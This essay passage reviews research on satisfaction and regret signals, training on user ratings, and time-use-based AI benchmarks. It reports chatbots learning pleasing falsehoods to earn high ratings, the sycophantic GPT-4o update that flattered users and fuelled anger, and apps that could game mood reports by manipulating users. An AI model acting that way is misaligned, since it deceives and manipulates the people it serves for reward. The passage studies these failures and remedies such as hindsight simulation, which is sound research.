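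Platforms can collect such answers by showing a short question, such as whether the post was worth the user's time, under a small random share of posts. This resembles experience sampling, although the question is about the post rather than the person's state. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used such surveys. The platforms train a model on the few answers they get and use it to predict everyone else's. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at 0.2, so the predictions explain about 4 percent of the variation in the answers.

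The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. People answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Asking whether a post is "worth your time" hardly separates good posts from adequate ones, because adequate posts meet that standard too. Cunningham and colleagues also note that a company can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting content it wants to demote for other reasons.

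One of their examples shows that engagement can be a poor guide even to later engagement. Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

Answers can be scarce when an app asks people how satisfied they are. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which uses a question based on the theory of experienced utility. Once someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video, the app may ask "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the viewer can choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The app asks on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent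 of the questions get a click, a far lower response rate than in experience-sampling studies. This yields less than one answer per 10,000 views.

To stop billions of clicks from outweighing these answers, the researchers gave the answers their own small part of the network and used its output to adjust the main ranking. They tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 percent, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 percent, and watch time rose by about half a percent.

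Li and colleagues take the extra watch time as a sign of lasting value, but a week is too short to tell better recommendations from more absorbing ones. The few people who answer may also differ from everyone else, and someone who swipes away after three seconds never sees the question. Surveys can still reach people who leave little other data. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommender that uses them to measure how satisfied its "passive" readers are.

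### Regret at the end of the day

Someone can be satisfied with each of forty videos and still wish she had gone to bed. For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Fu and colleagues studied 17 Android users for a week and collected 3,946 sessions. When participants opened an app during a sampled stretch of phone use, the phone prompted them for a reason. At eight each evening, they saw screenshots from those sessions and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they regretted each one.

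People most regretted sessions they had started with no specific goal, followed by sessions in which they meant to browse social media. They least regretted getting things done. Within social media apps, they most regretted looking at recommended posts and comments. When they opened one of these apps to communicate with someone, they ended up mainly doing something else more than 60 percent of the time.

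One participant explained that looking at Facebook was fine as a deliberate break but not as a way of putting off work. A log of clicks could not distinguish the two because the behaviour is identical, but a one-tap question about intention could. The study had 17 participants, so it is better evidence that intention matters than of how much. Its use of screenshots is worth copying because they give people something besides memory to base their judgements on.

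### Why a pleasing falsehood can score well

Regret reveals little about advice if the person never learns that the advice was wrong. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in chatbots that learn from users' ratings. A user who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how things will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction.

Suppose Maria asks a chatbot whether an evening singing course would fit around her shifts. The course is worth 5 to her if it fits and −5 if she pays and then misses most of the classes. Not enrolling is worth 0. Her expected value is

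value = p × 5 + (1 − p) × (−5)

where p is the probability that the course fits. The true probability is 0.2, so enrolling is worth −3 on average and she should stay away. If the chatbot falsely tells her that the course is very flexible, she may believe that p is 0.9, which makes enrolling look worth 4. She gives the conversation a high rating, and training makes such answers more common.

Liang and colleagues' remedy, hindsight simulation, delays the rating until an outcome is known. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates what the user does next and what happens. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot promised. In Maria's case it would use its own estimate of p, and the false answer would score about −3, below the 0 for an honest one. An imperfect simulation can still help. With an estimate of 0.4, enrolling would score −1,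 and the honest answer would still score higher. With an estimate of 0.6, the training would reward bad advice, but the chatbot would have gained nothing by exaggerating.

The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants, with a larger Llama model playing the customers and judges. When the assistants were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return it.

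| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows that the problem is hard to notice, because people were about equally pleased with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The experiment suited hindsight judgements, though, since the researchers set the requirement and one fact settled whether the purchase met it. No single fact would settle whether Maria should have joined a choir, and the friendships she might make there could take years to form. Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations.

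### The GPT-4o update

Approval in the moment can mislead even a company with many other checks, as it did OpenAI in April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

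OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

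OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so this was not a controlled experiment. The company believes that the changes together made the model sycophantic. It also considers thumbs-down data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

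The testing failure is more instructive than the training failure. OpenAI used users' immediate approval as part of both the training reward and the evaluation, so testing could miss a fault that this signal caused in training. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI has since promised to add one. An app that learns from mood ratings likewise needs to be tested on at least one measure that isn't used in training.

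### Changing the report or the person

An app that receives a reward whenever Maria reports feeling happy can earn it in several ways:

- It can suggest evenings that she enjoys more.
- It can ask how she feels mainly when she is likely to be cheerful.
- It can put her in a generous mood just before the question, with a compliment or a joke.
- It can change what she wants, for instance by suggesting undemanding evenings until she stops missing the choir.

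The designers intended only better evenings, but all four earn the same reward. Training strengthens whatever tends to come before a high rating, so the app could come to manipulate people without planning to.

There is good evidence that systems learn to influence reports. Liang and colleagues produced the effect in training, and the GPT-4o update probably involved it. There is less evidence of lasting changes in people. Milli and colleagues point out that users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, so after a few years even a chronological feed partly reflects what the algorithm showed them earlier. But Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. The effects may be small, slow, or confined to a few vulnerable people. For example, the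 average change would be 0.05 standard deviations if a tenth of users changed by half a standard deviation and nobody else changed.

Designers can have a separate program send prompts at random times with fixed wording, so that the app can't choose convenient moments. But the app could still influence Maria's answers by complimenting her earlier in the evening. Hindsight feedback removes the benefit of false promises, but the mathematics behind it is based on the assumption that a person's preferences are fixed. If the app has taught Maria to expect less from her evenings, she will also judge them kindly the next day.

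Another common safeguard limits how far training can change the system. In the form that Li and colleagues describe, the training maximises

average reward − β × distance from the original system's behaviour

A larger β penalises the system more for drifting into strange ways of earning the reward. It also slows useful learning, because the formula measures how much the behaviour has changed, not whether the change is good. The original system may already have been manipulative, as an engagement-based feed might be.

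Designers could also judge the app by what Maria wanted before she used it. She could describe in January how she would like to spend her evenings in June, and the designers could compare her with similar people who had no app. This would reveal some unwanted drift, but people are also glad of some changes. Someone who joins a choir may come to love music she would once have dismissed, and a rule against changing her tastes would have prevented that. Asking her whether she approves of the change doesn't fully solve the problem, because she would be answering after her tastes had changed.

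### The case against later judgement

Hindsight can also mislead, because memory gives too much weight to peaks and endings, as the studies of recall showed, and because luck affects how things turn out. Psychologists distinguish regret about how one decided from regret about the outcome. If Maria sensibly accepts a lift to choir practice and the car breaks down, she may regret going, and a system that learned from that one evening would wrongly avoid suggesting it again. Averaging over many evenings, real or simulated, reduces the effect of luck.

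People's answers about regret can also reverse depending on when they are asked. Guo and colleagues cite research by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, who found that people regret what they did more in the short term and what they failed to do more in the long term. Maria may regret an hour of scrolling when asked at eight in the evening, but in twenty years she may regret that she never sang. A system trained only on nightly regret would learn to keep her from wasting an hour, but it probably wouldn't learn to suggest the choir.

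Regret also partly measures broken intentions. People tend to feel more of it when they have departed from a plan, even if the unplanned hour was pleasant, because the decision is harder to justify. People may also construct their explanations after the fact. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made, and warn that the reasons people gave in PRISM may partly reflect thinking they did after choosing.

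A later answer deserves more weight than an earlier one when the person has learned something relevant in between. The buyers in Liang and colleagues' study had learned that their television lacked the resolution they needed. Someone who enjoys an evening of television, feels slightly embarrassed about it the next morning and happily does the same that night has learned nothing. The app could distinguish the two cases by asking what she knows now that she didn't know then. If she answers "nothing", the app should keep both ratings and ask which she wants it to act on.

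## Are time-use data a good test of AI systems?

Developers use time-use surveys to choose which tasks to test an AI system on, to decide how much each task should count, and to check whether simulated people spend their days like real ones. The surveys are a good source of tasks, since they already list what people do all day, but a poor basis for weighting them, because people spend much of their time on things no assistant can do for them. A simulation can also match the surveys exactly without containing any information about what a particular person wants.

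### Choosing the tasks

When researchers invent the tasks for a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing systems), it is hard to tell whether those tasks matter to anyone else. A time-use survey gives them an independent list of what people do. The household-robot benchmark *BEHAVIOR* (2021) drew its 100 activities from the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), and its mix of activity types roughly matches that of all the ATUS activities its designers could simulate.

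Limiting the list to what a simulator can handle excludes many activities. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a larger successor, collected activities from time-use surveys and the how-to website WikiHow. Before asking people what they wanted, the researchers dropped any activity that involved other people, live animals, or reading or watching media, or that took more than a day. The 2,090 activities that people rated therefore could not include bathing a toddler or walking a dog.

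*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's benchmark for digital assistants, has a wider range. It started from about 7,700 ATUS diaries for 2024 and from the Multinational Time Use Study, a database that sorts diaries from 25 countries into comparable categories. It merged similar activities, such as different kinds of travel, and left out paid work, which another OpenAI benchmark covers. Even rare tasks can appear in the diaries. If everyone did their taxes on exactly one day a year, about 21 of the 7,700 diaries would include it.

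Yang and colleagues warn that the list may miss newer tasks because the ATUS ends in 2021, but only the well-being module ends then. The diaries continue, and the researchers' own data include those from 2024.

### Minutes or money

Yang and colleagues considered weighting each activity by the time people spend on it, but decided that time is often a poor proxy for value. Choosing health insurance, for example, takes little time but can have large consequences. People spend far more time sleeping and eating, which an assistant can't do for them. In Qi and colleagues' ATUS sample, the average day has 1,193 minutes left after excluding paid work, and sleep and personal care take up 578 of them. Weighting by time would therefore have devoted nearly half the benchmark to those two activities.

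The researchers asked 3,837 people in the United States to imagine a digital "superassistant" that would give perfect advice, carry out digital tasks without mistakes and know their preferences perfectly. It couldn't do physical work, and they would still have to pay for anything it bought. For each of up to 30 activities, respondents gave the most they would have paid for its help over all of 2025. To limit the effect of a few very large answers, the researchers replaced the highest 5 percent for each activity with the 95th percentile. They then averaged the answers, including zeros.

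They divided a target of 800 tasks among the activities in proportion to these averages, rounding down. That left 148 categories with at least one task each. They estimate that help with these categories would be worth more than $1.7 trillion a year to Americans. The table shows some of the broad groups.

| Group of activities | Average per respondent, 2025 | US total |
|---|---|---|
| Household activities and services, including finances | $1,812 | $505 billion |
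| Caring for and helping others | $1,289 | $329 billion |
| Education | $654 | $190 billion |
| Volunteering | $386 | $100 billion |
| Socialising, relaxing and leisure | $282 | $77 billion |
| Government services and civic obligations | $159 | $46 billion |
| Sport, exercise and recreation | $136 | $35 billion |
| Eating and drinking | $13 | $3 billion |

The total is less reliable than the ranking. Across all the groups, including those not shown here, the averages add up to about $6,360 per person per year. But respondents priced each activity separately and saw only some of them, so they never had to fit that sum into a household budget. The total also depends on how finely the survey divides activities. Eating and drinking is a single item, while volunteering has separate items for computer work, teaching and telephone calls. If someone would offer $20 for help with anything useful,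 every item on the list adds $20 to their total.

More than half of the respondents, 2,011 people, failed at least one of five checks on their attention and understanding of the assistant. Excluding them was reasonable, because a person who thinks the assistant can mow the lawn is pricing a different product. But the researchers had recruited people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and income, and the 1,826 who remained may no longer match it. People with little experience of AI, for example, may have failed more often.

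Prices also depend on what people can afford. Suppose Ruth would pay $300 for help with planning holidays, while Maria can spare only $30 for help with claiming a benefit that would pay her rent. The benchmark would then give planning holidays ten times as much weight as claiming the benefit. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that paperwork keeps eligible households from claiming social services, yet the group that contains social services received less weight than leisure. They report no results by income, so the size of this bias is unknown. One remedy would be to give every respondent 100 points to divide among activities. Ruth and Maria would then count equally, although the points wouldn't show that Maria needs help more.

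As a check, the researchers compared the prices with household spending, with wages in related occupations and with people's feelings in the 2021 well-being module. These measures tracked the prices only moderately, accounting for about 40 percent of the variation (an R squared of about 0.4). That figure doesn't show how closely feelings alone tracked the prices, but the researchers add that how people feel during an activity doesn't consistently translate into willingness to pay for help with it.

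The finished benchmark has 169 tasks, so it can follow the weights only loosely. Its strength is that each task's writer had done the task several times and lived with the results for over a year. Each writer also wrote a scoring guide for the outcome that was right for them personally. An automated grader used these guides to score five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra. On 30 attempts that people also graded, the average score was 83.6 percent from people and 84.2 percent from the grader.

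Writers also supplied their past ChatGPT conversations, which can show whether a model is able to find out what someone wants. The model met 56 percent of the personal criteria when the task's notes contained the necessary fact, but only 33 percent when the fact was in past conversations. Some of that gap could come from harder criteria, so the researchers also moved facts from the notes into the conversations, and success fell from 56 to 42 percent. They then looked at criteria that the model always met, even though these should have depended on past conversations alone. In every case, the answer was also available elsewhere or could be guessed from the conversations' titles. LifeVal is therefore better evidence that a model can act on preferences it has been told than that it can learn them.

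### Wanting help and wanting the activity

For the robot benchmark, Li and colleagues asked 1,461 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to rate from 1 to 10 how much they wanted a robot to do each activity for them. Fifty people rated each activity. Scrubbing the bathroom floor scored near the top and playing games near the bottom. The benchmark includes the 909 highest-scoring activities and 91 from the earlier version.

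Ratings depend less directly on income than prices do. But individual respondents' average ratings ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, so either they differed greatly in how much they wanted robots or they used the scale very differently. Only about 6 percent reported a disability, although disabled people are among the people household robots might help most.

Comparing three activities shows how much the choice of measure matters. The ranking by time comes from the ATUS, the shares of unpleasant time from the Princeton survey, and the prices from LifeVal.

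| | By time spent | By share of time that is unpleasant | By price offered for digital help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating | 1st | 2nd (9.7%) | 3rd ($13) |
| Housework | 2nd | 1st (24.0%) | 1st ($1,812 for all household activities) |
| Exercise | 3rd | 3rd (7.4%) | 2nd ($136) |

A digital assistant can't scrub, so most of the price for household activities can't be for scrubbing. But scrubbing also ranks near the top in the robot survey. Eating drops from first place to last because people don't need or want anyone to do it for them.

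People can want help with an activity whether or not they want to do it themselves. People who would pay for a training plan want to exercise, whereas people who want a robot to scrub the floor would like to stop scrubbing. LifeVal's question covers both advice and automation, so people can name the same price whether they want to avoid an activity or do it well. A parent who would pay $200 for help with child care may want fewer hours of it or better ones. To separate the two, a follow-up question could ask whether people would spend more, less or the same amount of time on the activity if they had this help.

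### Invented days

Researchers also use surveys to check whether language models can invent believable days. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models*, Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3, now an old model, write a weekday's trips for 2,143 imaginary residents of Connecticut. They described each person and neighbourhood but gave the model no local travel data. For comparison, they fitted conventional statistical models to the state's travel survey. They scored each invented day from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the days of similar real people.

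Llama averaged 0.692 and the conventional models 0.628. Llama did better on the purposes of trips, while the conventional models did better on the number of trips and how long people stayed in each place. When the researchers pooled all the days and compared them with the whole survey, Llama again scored higher, with 0.779 against 0.706.

However, the score for individual days rewards ordinary ones. One of its four parts is

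trip score = 1 − min(1, |n − m| / m)

where n is the number of trips in the invented day and m is the average among comparable people. In the Connecticut survey, people made 3.72 trips a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Measured against that average, a day with four trips scores 0.92, while a day with eight trips scores 0, and so does a day at home. Real people have both kinds of day. Llama's scores also varied less than the conventional models' scores, which would happen if it gave nearly everyone a typical day. Scoring the real diaries in the same way would show how well an actual person's day does.

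Other research supports the suspicion that language models' answers vary too little. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine reasoning, asked each model the same questions many times. GPT-5.2's answers varied 72 percent as much as different people's answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 38 percent as much, and Claude Opus's only 10 percent.

Unusual days are even harder. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (Xia, Kuang and Hu, 2026) simulated residents of Philadelphia on a normal summer weekday and during a heatwave in July 2024. Some of the simulated people started with ATUS routines for their demographic group, while others decided what to do from general needs such as hunger. On the normal day, the correlation with real activity patterns was 0.912 with the routines and 0.528 without them. People without routines spent much of the day on biological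 needs and hardly any of it working. But the 0.912 correlation mainly shows that the simulation preserved the routines it was given.

The heatwave was a fairer test because the researchers compared the results with a household survey they hadn't used to build the simulation. The correlation was 0.836 with routines and 0.349 without. Yet the simulated people with routines changed their behaviour only 46 percent as much as real people did, and those without routines only 21 percent. An important baseline would be the normal ATUS routine, unchanged. It might also correlate well with the heatwave survey, since most people still sleep at night and work by day, but it would capture none of the change in behaviour.

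Average accuracy can also hide errors about particular groups. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (Wang, Guo and McCarty, 2026) used language models to fill in missing answers in a survey of 946 Florida residents about Hurricane Milton, which included questions on daily time use. The best method had a slightly smaller typical error than the next best (1.439 against 1.496), and its errors almost cancelled out. But the models' predictions were systematically too low for people with several disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability.

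### Why a perfect match can know nobody

Randomly reassigning the real diaries among the people who kept them would beat every simulation described above. The total hours, the order of activities and the number of unusual days would stay exactly right, but most predictions about individuals would be wrong. Shuffling the diaries only among people of the same age, sex and occupation would also keep these statistics right within each group.

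An experiment with simulated residents of Tokyo came close to demonstrating this. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) repeatedly compared its simulation with population statistics and had a language model adjust the instructions for groups of simulated people to shrink the differences. The adjustments cut the simulation's divergence from Japan's 2021 time-use survey from 0.066 to 0.0016, where zero is a perfect match. The researchers then kept the adjustments but removed the personal profiles, which included age, job, household and personality. The divergence rose only to 0.0091, about a seventh of what it had been with full profiles and no adjustments.

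Bougie and colleagues also tested how well the full simulation could predict which of five well-being classes 1,200 real survey respondents belonged to. It scored 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while a standard machine-learning model trained on real activity and location data scored 0.45. The researchers warn that fitting averages can suppress rare but realistic routines, even though they built in a penalty for making people too alike. The office simulation described earlier had a related fault, since its totals were nearly perfect but it had far too many changes of activity.

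Matching a population is the right goal when the question is about a population. In *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026) used the ATUS to correct location data from about 760,000 phones in three American cities. If people with a certain daily pattern made up 10 percent of phone users in a demographic group but 20 percent of its ATUS respondents, each of those users would count twice. The weighting reduced the mismatch in time use by about 15 percent and the mismatch in the structure of people's days, which the researchers hadn't calibrated directly, by 17 percent. A city could reasonably use the weighted data to plan its buses, but not to learn where any passenger would rather be.

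Predicting the right person's day would be a real advance on shuffled diaries, but it would still only predict what she does. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ActivityEditor* that travel surveys record what people did but not the planning behind it. To train a model to edit schedules, they gave GPT-5.2 a flawed draft schedule and the person's actual day, and had it write the missing reasoning. This may teach a model to produce realistic schedules, but the reasons are GPT-5.2's guesses.

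### Tests that only look personal

Some researchers build "digital twins", models meant to answer as particular people would. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) showed people's Facebook posts to four older language models and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person. They compared the answers with two baselines, one drawn from the general distribution of scores and one in which the model saw no posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. The models did best for people near the middle of each scale, where guessing the average is already nearly right.

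The choice of correlation matters too. If a twin predicts that Maria likes holidays more than tax forms and music more than traffic, its answers will correlate well with hers across questions, but they would correlate almost as well with anybody's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) instead measures, for each question, how well the twins' answers distinguish people who score high from those who score low. By that measure, agreement between twins and their humans was modest.

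### A stronger test

A better test would build on the study of nurses proposed earlier, which compares one person's choices between the same two activities in different situations. Time-use surveys could supply common pairs, such as phoning a friend and watching television. For several weeks, researchers would use participants' phones to ask them at random moments which of two things they would rather do next, after checking that both were possible. On a random tenth of these occasions, the researchers would help participants do what they chose, perhaps by paying for a taxi or a babysitter, so that the answers had consequences. The next day, participants would say whether they would still make the same choice. The AI system could learn from some of the choices and would then have to predict the rest.

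An invented example shows which baselines an AI system should beat. Half the participants are like Maria and half are like Tom, who phones friends to unwind after work. The table gives the share of occasions on which each would rather phone a friend than watch television.

| | Free afternoon | After a late shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Tom | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Everyone | 65% | 45% | 55% |

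A system that knows only each person's average will always predict the phone call and will be right 55 percent of the time. A system that also knows the average effect of a late shift will predict a call on free afternoons and television after work, and will be right 60 percent of the time. It will seem to understand Maria, because it will be right about her 85 percent of the time, but it will be right about Tom only 35 percent of the time. A system that has learned how the situation changes each person's preference would be right 75 percent of the time, which is the most that any system could be expected to reach. So in this example, a system has to be right more than 60 percent of the time to show that it knows people's context-dependent preferences.

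Real participants would need to answer often. Researchers would need about 16 of Tom's choices on free afternoons alone to show that his 40 percent differs from everyone's 65 percent by two standard errors. They could ask each person fewer questions by grouping people with similar patterns. The held-out choices should include new people and new situations, such as the first week of a new job. Researchers should also report results separately for rare situations and for disadvantaged groups.

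The next-day answers should stay out of the training data so that they can show whether the system has learned only what Maria wants on impulse.
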